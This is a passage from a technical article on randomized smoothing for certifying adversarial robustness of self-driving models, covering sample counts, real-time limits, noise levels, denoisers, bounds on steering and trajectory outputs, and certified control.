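3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence limit for pA. This is the value at which so many votes or more would turn up with a probability of only α, the failure probability, usually 0.001.
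4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The second step has to use fresh copies. If straight and left really have half the votes each, picking whichever came out ahead and then calculating the limit from the same votes would double the failure probability, because a chance lead for either one could produce a false certificate.

The number of copies limits the radius even when every vote agrees. If all n votes are for "straight", the confidence limit is α^(1/n), because a choice with that probability would get all n votes with probability α. The table gives the resulting radius for α = 0.001, and the radius when 90% of the copies agree.

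| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003σ | abstains |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ |

Fewer than ten copies can't certify anything at this failure probability, because a fair coin has a 1 in 512 chance of landing heads nine times in a row, which is too high. At the other end, ten times as many copies add little, since with 90% agreement even an unlimited number would certify a radius of only 1.28σ.

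The certified radius is measured from the image the model received, which may already have been attacked. If the perturbation was smaller than the radius, the original image also lies within it, so the smoothed model made the same choice it would have made without the attack. That choice may still be wrong, because the theorem proves only that the choice stays the same within the radius.

### What fits into a 50-millisecond frame

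A driving model that runs at 20 frames per second has 50 milliseconds for each decision. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. In that time, the driving model would receive 2,200 frames and a car at 50 km/h would travel 1.5 kilometres. The same card could process 45 copies in 50 milliseconds, and if all 45 gave the same answer, the certified radius would be 1.07σ. Newer graphics cards are faster, but many driving models are also much larger. If a model takes 10 milliseconds per image and the computer can't process several at once, there is time for only five copies per frame, which is too few to certify any radius.

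One compromise is to certify recorded images in the laboratory and take only a quick vote among noisy copies on the road. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' predictions took 0.15 seconds, or three frames. The vote abstains if the winner's lead could be due to chance, which happened on 12% of the photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit this to make the car abstain. In the driving example, a perturbation of norm 0.5 is inside the certified radius but can cut the share for "straight" from 90% to 61%. With 100 votes and a failure probability of 0.001, the winner needs at least 67 votes to 33, so the car would usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead. The car would still need a safe fallback for when it abstains, as it would after an alarm from an attack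 detector.

The failure probability also adds up over a drive, because it applies to each certificate separately:

20 frames per second × 3,600 seconds × 0.001 = 72 per hour

So the usual setting allows up to 72 expected failures of the confidence limit in every hour of driving. In a failure, the limit comes out above the true pA, so the stated radius may be too large. This does harm only if an attack is larger than the true radius but within the stated one. To expect at most one failure in 1,000 hours, α has to fall to about 0.000000014. With 100,000 copies, this reduces the best possible radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.57σ, but with 100 copies the radius drops from 1.50σ to 0.97σ.

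### How much noise to add

More noise makes the radius larger for the same vote, but it also hides more of the picture. The usual measure of the trade-off is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the model gets right with a certificate of at least r. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give these figures for ImageNet, with 10,000 copies per image:

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
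|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The zero in the first row comes from the sampling limit, since even 10,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5 certify a radius of at most 1.6.

The last row shows the method that Sun and colleagues propose, in which a separate network sets the noise level for each image. An attacker could try to change that noise level, so Sun and colleagues smooth this network too and certify that its output stays constant within a radius. The final certified radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's, and the two failure probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, this took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1. The gain on ImageNet is modest. Choosing the noise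 for each image avoids the collapse at a radius of 2.0, but up to 1.5 the plain model with σ = 0.5 does slightly better, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier only for their own method.

The base model also has to learn to give accurate outputs on noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that training ImageNet models on noisy images raised certified accuracy at radius 0 from 0.4% to 56.5% at σ = 0.5. An existing driving model would therefore usually need retraining before smoothing could certify much. Alpamayo may be a partial exception, because it tolerated heavy random noise equivalent to σ = 0.27. But certifying a large radius requires almost the same output on nearly every noisy copy, and Alpamayo's average path error can't show whether its outputs were that consistent.

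For driving there is a further difficulty, which photographs of single objects largely hide. Removing a small object from a picture is also a perturbation, with an l2 norm of its own. In an image 224 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a pedestrian 24 metres away covers about 3 by 8 pixels. If the pedestrian differs from the background by 0.1 in every colour value, the norm of the difference is

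√(3 × 8 × 3) × 0.1 ≈ 0.85

A model with a certified radius of 1 on this image makes the same choice whether or not the pedestrian is there, so a radius that large is a defect if the right choice depends on the pedestrian. Higher resolution would help because the pedestrian would cover more pixels.

### Removing the noise first

The theorem holds for any base model, including one that begins by cleaning up its input. In denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, each noisy copy passes through a denoiser and then through an ordinary classifier:

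f(x + noise) = classifier(denoiser(x + noise))

The classifier then doesn't need to have been trained on noisy images. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove noise over many steps, but the team ran theirs only once, at the step whose noise level matched σ, and used its estimate of the clean image.

The estimate is imperfect. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the cleaned image differs from the original by

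σ × (actual noise − estimated noise)

so the error tends to grow with the noise level. Their remedy resembles adversarial training. They draw random noise, adjust it by one gradient step so that the denoised image confuses the classifier more, and train the classifier on the result. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet with the original results of Cohen and colleagues.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
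|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Classifier also trained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Classifier trained on adjusted noise (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last three rows come from 100 test photographs, so the 74% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and the order of the last two rows is less certain than it looks. The rise since 2019 is too large to be chance. Accuracy has improved at the same radii, while the radii have stayed within the same order of magnitude.

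Denoising makes the time problem worse because the ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters and has to run on every noisy copy. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes a single network that learns to treat noisy and clean versions of an image alike, so it doesn't need a separate denoiser.

Carlini and colleagues called the denoiser's errors hallucinations, and they could be serious on a road. Where noise hides a distant cyclist, a denoiser is likely to replace the cyclist with plausible tarmac. If it does so on nearly every noisy copy of the image, the smoothed model will output "straight" with a large certified radius, and the car will hit the cyclist.

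### Cutting the number of copies

The simplest saving is to accept a shorter radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly shorten the radius by about 20%. The reason is that the confidence limit lies below pA by roughly

3.1 × √(pA(1 − pA)/n)

for α = 0.001, and this gap is already small at n = 1,000. The loss is greater when the votes are nearly unanimous. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 costs 12% of the radius at 90% agreement but 35% at full agreement. Seferis and colleagues also use their formula to predict whether further sampling could reach a required radius, so that a test can stop early if it couldn't.

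An ordinary confidence limit is valid only if the number of copies is fixed in advance. Checking after every batch and stopping at the first good result raises the chance that the limit is wrong. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) replaces the single limit with a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with a total failure probability of α. Sampling can then stop as soon as the radius is large enough, or continue if 100,000 copies are too few. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, this cut the time for an ImageNet certificate from 123.5 seconds to 24.9 seconds, which is still about 500 frames, with almost the same certified accuracy.

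Lin and colleagues' own method replaces the noisy runs with a calculation. It treats most of the network as linear near the image and derives the vote shares from that approximation. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, they report a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0, while direct sampling of such a network gave 8.4%. Direct sampling with 100,000 noisy copies is close to exact, so the higher figure can't describe the same smoothed model and should not count as proof.

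Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, trained a second network to predict the vote shares from a single clean image. They measured how far it overestimates the winner's share on a set of held-out images, and they subtract a fixed safety margin from every later prediction:

radius = σΦ⁻¹(predicted share − margin)

One run of this network replaces 10,000 runs on noisy images, and certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling on four image collections. Preparing the training data takes a lot of computation, but the method uses less in total than ordinary sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 images. A camera at 20 frames per second records that many in about an hour.

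Park and colleagues' method appears to solve the 50-millisecond problem, but its guarantee is much weaker. The main results allow a failure probability of 0.25, which at 20 frames per second means up to 18,000 expected failures an hour, although the paper also tests stricter settings, down to 0.01. More seriously, the safety margin is valid only for images that resemble the held-out ones. Park and colleagues treat this as a problem of changing conditions and suggest monitoring or recalibration, but an attacker can choose a perturbation specifically to make the second network overconfident. The car would act on that network's output, and because the network is not itself smoothed, PGD can attack it directly.

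### What a radius of 0.5 means in grey levels

A certified radius of 0.5 sounds like half the range from black to white. That is true only if the attacker changes a single colour value. An attacker who spreads the change over the whole image gets much less. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388:

0.5 / 388 ≈ 0.0013, or a third of one grey level

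Pixel values in a stored image are whole grey levels, so an attacker with this budget could move only about 11% of the values, by one level each. The usual l-infinity budget in attacks on driving models is far larger:

8/255 × 388 ≈ 12.2

The l2 radius would have to be 24 times as large to cover that attack. The table gives the same calculation for the image sizes of four driving models.

| Image | Colour values | l2 norm when every value moves by 8/255 | Change per value that a radius of 0.5 covers |
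|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet, 66 × 200 | 39,600 | 6.2 | 0.64 grey levels |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.33 |
| TransFuser, 160 × 704 | 337,920 | 18.2 | 0.22 |
| DiffusionDrive, 256 × 1,024 | 786,432 | 27.8 | 0.14 |
| GTRS, 512 × 2,048 | 3,145,728 | 55.6 | 0.07 |

The last column somewhat understates the change that can be certified for large images. Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution image can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels share much of their information. If the resolution doubles in both directions, averaging blocks of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and the radius can both double. The norm of an attack that changes every value by a fixed amount also doubles, so at best the covered change stays at the same fraction of a grey level as the image grows.

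In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues state the general rule that, for normal noise, an l-infinity certificate is the l2 certificate divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. The penalty is mild when d is small. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to records of network traffic, and its figures imply that only about 14 to 27 features count towards d, so the divisor is around 4 or 5. Even there, the certified radii of 0.05 and 0.15 are smaller than the 0.19 to 0.26 needed to cover its l-infinity attacks fully.

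The perturbations within an l-infinity budget form a cube. In d dimensions, the cube's corners are √d times as far from the centre as its faces. The certified ball has to contain the corners to cover the whole budget, and attacks such as FGSM produce perturbations at those corners.

Could a different kind of noise do better? Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that it can't do much better. For a given lead in the vote, any noise that certifies an l-infinity budget for every possible base model must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to the budget times √d, on nearly all pixels. With normal noise and 99% agreement, certifying 8/255 on a 224 by 224 image takes

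σ = 12.2 / Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 5.2

which is more than five times the distance from black to white. To bring the noise back down to about 0.14, a model would have to average the picture into a mosaic of 6 by 6 coloured squares. That might be enough to tell a road from a car park, but not to find a pedestrian.

Blum and colleagues' result applies to certificates that hold for any base model. A method that uses the network's weights, such as interval bound propagation, could avoid this limit if its ranges stayed narrow enough on large networks.

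## Bounds on steering angles and planned trajectories

When a smoothed model chooses between left, straight and right, the vote shares can shift without changing the winning choice. A steering angle is continuous, so almost any change to the image moves it a little. For continuous outputs, smoothing can prove lower and upper limits on the smoothed output that hold for every perturbation up to a given l2 norm. The distance between these limits depends on how the smoothed model combines its outputs on noisy copies of the image.

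### Averaging the noisy outputs

The obvious choice is the average. If the base model f always outputs a number between l and u, the smoothed model is

g(x) = average of f(x + noise)

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, give a bound for this average. It starts by rescaling the average to lie between 0 and 1:

a = (g(x) − l) / (u − l)

The worst base model is the same as for a vote. It outputs u on one side of a flat cut through the cloud of noisy images and l on the other. A perturbation δ shifts the cloud across the cut, which gives

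lowest g(x + δ) = l + (u − l) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − ‖δ‖/σ)

highest g(x + δ) = l + (u − l) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Suppose that steering runs from −1 to 1 and the noisy outputs average 0, so a is 0.5. A perturbation with an l2 norm of σ could then move the average to

−1 + 2 × Φ(1) = 0.68

That is two thirds of the way to full lock. Deng and colleagues counted a shift of 0.3 as a successful attack, and this bound rules out such a shift only for perturbations smaller than 0.39σ.

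The bound is loose because it uses only the average output. A model that outputs 0 on every noisy copy gets the same range as one that steers fully left on half of them and fully right on the rest. The range is also widest in the middle of the scale, so the guarantee is weakest when the car is driving straight, which is most of the time. If the average is 0.9, the same perturbation can lower it by at most 0.42.

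The bound is proportional to u − l, so narrowing the range of allowed outputs tightens it. If the software clips the base model's steering to ±0.1 at motorway speed, the largest shift falls from 0.68 to 0.068. There is no bound for a model whose output is unlimited.

### Taking the median instead

Chiang and colleagues' own method replaces the average with the median, the value that half of the noisy outputs fall below. Under a perturbation of norm up to ε, the median stays between two percentiles of the noisy outputs for the original image:

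lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ)

upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

For ε = σ, the median steering angle is bounded by the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy outputs. To prove the upper bound, let t be the 84th percentile and classify each output by whether it is at or below t. Without the perturbation, 84% of the outputs are. By the theorem for votes, a perturbation of norm σ leaves that share at 50% or more, so the median is still at or below t. The same argument in the other direction gives the 16th percentile as the lower bound.

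This range is narrow if the base model's outputs vary little under noise. The table compares the two methods for steering values between −1 and 1. The last column assumes that the noisy outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02.

| Norm of perturbation | Largest shift of the average | Median stays between | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 0.20 | 40th and 60th percentiles | 0.005 |
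| 0.5σ | 0.38 | 31st and 69th | 0.01 |
| σ | 0.68 | 16th and 84th | 0.02 |
| 2σ | 0.95 | 2nd and 98th | 0.04 |

If the outputs under noise split evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the 16th and 84th percentiles are −0.5 and 0.5, and the certificate is almost useless. A model that hasn't been trained on noisy images is unlikely to give outputs consistent enough for a useful certificate.

As with a vote, the car can compute the range from an image that an attacker has already changed. The range then includes the median for the clean image if the perturbation was no larger than ε.

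The smallest and largest outputs from just 45 noisy copies enclose the 16th and 84th percentiles with a failure probability below 0.001. Cohen and colleagues' graphics card could process that many ImageNet-sized copies in 50 milliseconds. However, the range between these outputs is wider than the range between the percentiles, and certifying against a perturbation of 3σ would take more than 5,000 copies.

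Chiang and colleagues tested the method on object detectors, not steering. They smoothed YOLOv3 with σ = 0.25 and 2,000 noisy copies per image, and certified its boxes on 5,000 MS-COCO photographs against perturbations with a norm of up to 0.36. A box counted as certified if no such perturbation could change its label or reduce its overlap with the true box to below half. Smoothing reduced average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 48.7% to 32.0%, and certified average precision was only 4.2%.

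An attack on the smoothed detector lowered the share of objects found by just 1.1%, so the paper concluded that the certificate was probably far too pessimistic. But the attack estimated its gradients from only five noisy copies of the image, and a stronger one might have done more damage. Detection is also a harder case than steering, because the number and order of the boxes can change from one noisy copy to the next.

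### Treating a path as one object

A planned path consists of many numbers, and taking the median of each one separately can give a path that the model never produced. Suppose the model plans paths from three noisy copies of the input, and their sideways positions at two successive waypoints are (3, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3) metres. The median at each waypoint is 0, so the smoothed path goes straight ahead, although none of the three did.

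Centre smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein introduced in *Center Smoothing* (2021), treats the output as a whole. It needs only a measure of distance between two outputs, which for paths could be the largest gap between matching waypoints. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input.

If a ball of radius R around this centre holds more than 84% of the noisy paths, it will still hold more than half of them after a perturbation of norm σ. The new centre is that of the smallest ball holding at least half of the new paths, so this ball's radius is at most R. The two balls must have a path in common, because one holds at least half of the new paths and the other holds more than half. This certifies that the perturbation moves the centre by at most 2R.

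Finding the smallest ball exactly can take too long, so Kumar and Goldstein use the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. The smoothed path is then always one that the model proposed, but the bound loosens to 3R. If R is 25 centimetres, an attacker might move the path by 75 centimetres, slightly more than it takes to put a centred car outside a highway lane.

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on face detection, generated images and image reconstruction. For face boxes in the CelebA dataset, they certified perturbations with norms from 0.1 to 0.5. With noise half as large as the perturbation, the typical certificate guaranteed that the attacked box would overlap the original by at least 80%. Each certificate took one to three minutes to compute.

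### Trimming the extremes

Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, define robustness through probability. The user chooses an acceptable range, such as within 0.05 of the correct steering value, and a probability P. The certificate then guarantees that, for every perturbation up to the certified radius, the output is acceptable with probability at least P. For a single run on one noisy copy, the radius is

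R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

where p is the share of noisy outputs that are acceptable without a further perturbation. If p is 0.99 and the user asks for 0.9, the radius is 1.04σ. If the user asks for 0.99 as well, it is zero.

Combining several noisy runs can raise the probability of an acceptable output, but one extreme output can move an ordinary average out of the acceptable range. In their later work on alpha-smoothing, Miri Rekavandi and colleagues sort the outputs, remove a fixed share from each end and average the rest. If the number of unacceptable outputs is no greater than the number removed from each end, all the remaining outputs are acceptable, and so is their average. The binomial distribution gives the probability that this condition holds.

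With 50 noisy copies, each acceptable with a probability of 90%, the result is acceptable with these probabilities:

no trimming: 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

15% trimmed from each end: 94%

20% trimmed from each end: 99%

The first figure is for the worst case, where a single bad output is extreme enough to ruin the average. With 20% trimming, an attacked image needs only 90% acceptable outputs to meet a 99% guarantee. If 99% are acceptable before the attack, the certified radius is 1.04σ instead of zero.

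The main test is closer to driving than the one on face boxes. It used DSAC*, a system that works out a camera's position from one image, on 1,633 images from three scenes in the Cambridge Landmarks collection. The acceptable error was 1 metre in one scene and 5 metres in the other two, and P was 0.8 or 0.9. Images with poor lighting or blocked views often received no certificate.

These guarantees are weak for road driving. An error of 5 metres exceeds the width of a lane, and P = 0.8 would allow four unacceptable outputs a second at 20 frames per second. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues also estimated p with only 75% confidence. In the scene with the least noise (σ = 0.05), they could not certify an l2 radius above 0.1 with their settings. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 1.2 million values in each image, changes each value by about a fiftieth of a grey level.

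### Using the spread and slope of the outputs

Alpha-smoothing checks only whether each output is acceptable, which discards information about how the outputs vary. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, return to the plain average but also measure the standard deviation s of the noisy outputs. Their certificate bounds how far the smoothed output can move from its value on the unperturbed input, so it doesn't require a correct answer.

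The perturbation changes how likely each noisy image is. The resulting shift in the average can be no larger than s multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratio between the new and old likelihoods. For normal noise that gives

largest shift = s × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)

Zhang and Frank then add the slope G, the length of the smoothed output's gradient. Part of the variation among the noisy outputs comes from this slope, and they can account for it separately:

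largest shift = √(s² − σ²G²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R × G

Using the slope helps most when the perturbation is small compared with the noise. At R = 0.28σ, the first formula allows a shift of 0.29s, while the second allows only 0.06s if the smoothed output is locally flat. At R = 2σ, the two formulas allow nearly the same shift, 7.3s and 7.0s. If the noisy outputs followed a normal distribution, the median would move by at most 2s at this radius.

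The tests, presented in July 2026, used no driving data. In the first, a network estimated how far 100 handwritten digits had been rotated, with an allowed shift of 10 degrees. The full method, which also uses the known limits of the output, certified an average radius of 0.210, compared with 0.120 for alpha-smoothing. In the second, a network estimated the ages of people in 100 photographs, with an allowed shift of six years. The average radius was 2.15 for the full method and 0.82 for alpha-smoothing.

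The radius of 2.15 in the age result means little without the network's accuracy under the noise used, which had a standard deviation of 0.75, three quarters of the distance from black to white. The radius is large, covering a change of about five grey levels in every value of a 64 by 64 pixel image, but a network that gave everyone the same age would get an even larger certificate. The comparison with alpha-smoothing isn't quite even either. Both methods used a probability of 0.9, but it is the chance of an acceptable output in alpha-smoothing and the confidence in the measurements in Zhang and Frank's method.

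Their confidence limits for s and G are approximations that become exact only as the number of noisy copies grows without limit. When they attacked the 100 digits with PGD, it found damaging perturbations inside the certified radius for two of them, so those two certificates were false. That is within the 5% they expected at their confidence level, but a car whose certificates were false 2% of the time would produce a false one every 2.5 seconds.

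### A path left and a path right

All these averages can fall between two good predictions and be worse than either, which matters more in driving than in estimating ages. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road and the car can pass 2 metres to its left or 2 metres to its right. If the planner goes left on half of the noisy copies and right on the other half, the average path goes straight into the obstacle.

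The certificate does not reveal the mistake. The sideways position lies between −2 and 2 metres and averages 0, so a perturbation of 0.1σ can shift the average by at most

4 × (Φ(0.1) − 0.5) ≈ 0.16 metres

This correctly guarantees that the path stays within 16 centimetres of the obstacle's centre.

Trimming doesn't solve the problem. If 55% of the copies go left and 45% go right, removing 35% from each end leaves twice as many left paths as right ones, and their average passes only 0.67 metres to the left of the centre. The median is the left path, but its certificate for a perturbation of σ extends from one side of the obstacle to the other. Centre smoothing also returns a real path, but its certificate is even wider, allowing a shift of 8 to 12 metres, because a ball around the left path must reach the right path 4 metres away to hold more than 84% of the copies.

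Clustered smoothing, which Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, treats the two sides separately. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on many noisy copies and group similar outputs into clusters.
2. Trim the extremes within each cluster.
3. Average what remains, again within each cluster.
4. Pick one cluster's average at random, with a probability proportional to the cluster's size.

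The guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the result falls inside a set of boxes, one for each cluster. It holds for all perturbations up to a chosen l2 norm.

Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method on L-GAP, a set of simulated drives in which a driver either turns left in front of an oncoming vehicle or waits. The model predicted the turning vehicle's movements over the next two seconds from its past movements. In each of 200 cases, the oncoming car went ahead if the model gave at least a 95% chance that the other driver would wait. Both vehicles went in 16.5% of cases with alpha-smoothing, 7.5% with plain averaging and 2.5% with clustering. An oncoming car that always waited would score zero on this measure, so part of the improvement may come from the car waiting more often.

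In a second test, a simulated drone had to fly through one of two gaps between obstacles. In the 100 flights that Figueiredo and colleagues illustrate, the original controller crashed 36 times, the alpha-smoothed one 41 times and the clustered one 10 times. The alpha-smoothed controller often averaged the two routes and flew towards the obstacle between them.

Using this in a car would raise two difficulties. Figueiredo and colleagues point out that the proof requires the same clusters for the clean and the attacked image. A car receives only one of these images, and if it forms new clusters from an attacked one, the proof no longer applies. Picking a cluster at random also suits prediction, where both outcomes are possible, better than planning, because a car that picks left in one frame and right in the next could keep switching until it is too late to do either.

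### Voting among thousands of candidates

A planner that chooses from a fixed list of paths, such as GTRS, can avoid averaging. The planner picks one path for each noisy copy of the input, and the car follows the path picked most often, so the output is always a path from the list. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies directly to a list of any length.

The difficulty is that many candidates are nearly the same. Suppose that five paths close to the lane centre receive 22%, 20%, 18%, 16% and 14% of the votes, and the remaining 10% go elsewhere. The certified radius for the winner is

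σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(0.22) − Φ⁻¹(0.20)) ≈ 0.035σ

Voting on individual paths gives a tiny certified radius, even though 90% of the noisy copies agree on staying in the lane. If the car first counts votes by group of paths, "keep to the lane" wins with 90% and a radius of 1.28σ. The car can then follow the most popular path in that group. Within that radius, an attacker may still be able to change the path, but not the group. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) uses the same idea to certify a set of safe labels for a controller.

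Engineers would have to fix the groups in advance, for the same reason that clusters can't be redrawn for each image. Some nearly identical paths will fall on opposite sides of any border between two groups, and a split vote there could again leave the car without a useful certificate. Grouping also protects only the choice between groups. If "keep to the lane" includes both braking and accelerating, an attack might stop the car from braking without changing the winning group.

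### Smoothing predictions of other vehicles

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, March 2026) has the most detailed results under attack of any driving study of smoothing. It tests two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, that predict where another vehicle will go from its recent track rather than from images. The attacker is the other vehicle, which slightly alters its own past movements, within what a real car could do, to make the prediction as wrong as possible.

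The smoothed model averages its predictions over 20 noisy copies of the track. Schumann and colleagues added the noise either to the vehicle's positions or to its control inputs, such as acceleration. They tested the method on L-GAP and on rounD, a collection of real traffic at German roundabouts. The table gives the average distance between predicted and true positions, first without smoothing and then with it, for one of the better settings in each case.

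| Model and data | No attack | Attack of up to 0.25 m | Attack of up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.12 → 0.38 m | 4.99 → 0.49 m | 6.34 → 1.10 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.54 → 0.49 m | 0.66 → 0.54 m | 0.75 → 0.57 m |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.47 → 0.47 m | 0.66 → 0.64 m | 2.06 → 2.02 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.17 → 1.16 m | 1.87 → 1.51 m | 2.95 → 1.43 m |

The drop from 4.99 to 0.49 metres is impressive, but it occurred in the combination most vulnerable to attack, it required noise during training, and the error without an attack tripled. When Schumann and colleagues applied the same smoothing to the ordinary Trajectron++, the error under attack was 2.82 metres. With four times as much noise, it rose to 10.60 metres, twice the error with no defence. For Trajectron++ on L-GAP, smoothing made almost no difference.

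Some of the attacks were probably too weak. In the last row, the smoothed ADAPT does better against the 1-metre attack than against the 0.25-metre one, although an attacker allowed 1 metre could have used the 0.25-metre attack. The smoothed models' true worst-case errors may therefore be higher than those in the table.

Schumann and colleagues did not calculate a certificate, and they left open whether existing theorems would give useful ranges. With 20 copies and a failure probability of 0.001 for each limit, median smoothing could certify a radius of at most about 0.55σ. Schumann and colleagues knew of no earlier use of smoothing for trajectory prediction, but *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) had already used it to calculate guaranteed bounds on pedestrians' predicted paths.

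*TrajRS* (2026) certifies that a pedestrian's predicted path stays within a safety threshold of the true path. One version of the certificate covers the best of several predicted paths, and the other covers all of them. The true path is known only afterwards, so the method can certify a model on recordings but can't supply a range while the car is driving.

Tracks are much easier to certify than images because they contain far fewer numbers. The L-GAP model of Figueiredo and colleagues takes 18 inputs, so converting an l2 radius to an l-infinity budget means dividing by about 4. For TransFuser's camera image, the divisor is 581.

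### Steering from camera images

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a smoothing certificate for an end-to-end planner that drives from camera images. The nearest result is for position estimates on the Cambridge Landmarks dataset, and those estimates don't control a car.

*PRIMA* (2021) certifies steering angles without randomised smoothing. It analyses a network's weights and bounds all the values that each layer could produce. It calculated guaranteed ranges of steering angles for camera images from the Udacity driving dataset, including with an l-infinity budget of 2/255. The network was adversarially trained and had more than 100,000 neurons.

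Smoothing would struggle to match that perturbation budget of 2/255. On an image of PilotNet's size, covering it takes an l2 radius of 1.56. Keeping the median output between the 16th and 84th percentiles would then require noise with a standard deviation of 1.56, more than one and a half times the difference between black and white.

Measuring how wide smoothing's ranges are for a current planner at smaller radii would take fairly little effort. Someone would have to run the planner on a few thousand noisy copies of each recorded image and report the 16th and 84th percentiles for every waypoint.

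## From a bounded output to a bounded drive

Even if every waypoint in every frame had a narrow certified range, the car could still crash. A certificate limits one output for one image, but safety depends on a long sequence of outputs, each of which affects the next image. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes this problem for aircraft and reports sequences of image changes that made a neural network steer one off its taxiway.

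### Why certified frames do not make a certified drive

A certified answer can be wrong, because smoothing proves only that the answer stays the same.

Permitted errors also add up over successive frames. Suppose median smoothing guarantees that no attack within the budget can shift the steering by more than 0.01 radians in any frame. The guarantee still allows a shift of the full 0.01 radians in the same direction in every frame, which at 20 m/s moves an uncorrected car 0.71 metres sideways in one second.

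Engineers might certify all 200 frames of a recorded ten-second drive, but once the attack has made the car drift half a metre, the camera takes pictures that are not in the recording, and the certificates don't cover them. The car could compute new certificates as it drives, but each would only bound how much the attack can change the output at the car's current position, not how far it can move the car from the path it would have taken without the attack.

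A vote among a few fixed commands avoids the drift, because a certified command doesn't change at all. If every frame has a certificate larger than the attack, the attacked car does exactly what it would have done anyway. But one uncertified frame breaks the chain. If 99% of frames have a large enough certificate, independently of one another, the chance that 200 in a row have one is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

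### Passing the certified range to a controller

In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, Yang, Kim and colleagues ask the camera for only one thing, an estimate of how well the tyres grip the road. They measure grip as cornering stiffness, the sideways force that a tyre produces per radian of sideways slip. A smoothed network either classifies the weather or road surface, or estimates the stiffness directly. Both versions produce a range of possible values, which goes to an L1 adaptive controller, a type of controller designed to cope with unknown quantities. It works roughly like this:

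1. It picks the highest speed at which the steering stays stable for every stiffness in the range.
2. Using one value from the range, it predicts how the car should move.
3. It compares the prediction with the car's measured motion and attributes the difference to the unknown grip.
4. It adjusts the steering to cancel that difference, with a filter that removes very fast corrections.

If the true stiffness lies in the range, existing theorems guarantee that the car's motion and steering stay within fixed limits of the ideal. Yang and colleagues don't convert those limits into metres, so they prove that the car is stable but not that it stays in its lane.

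### Mistakes that are safe to make

Some wrong labels only make the car more careful. For each weather label, Yang and colleagues list the labels that would be safe to confuse it with:

| Label | Cornering stiffness (newtons per radian) | Safe labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 80,000–120,000 | All four |
| Light rain | 60,000–80,000 | Light rain, heavy rain, snow |
| Heavy rain | 40,000–60,000 | Heavy rain, snow |
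| Snow | 20,000–40,000 | Snow only |

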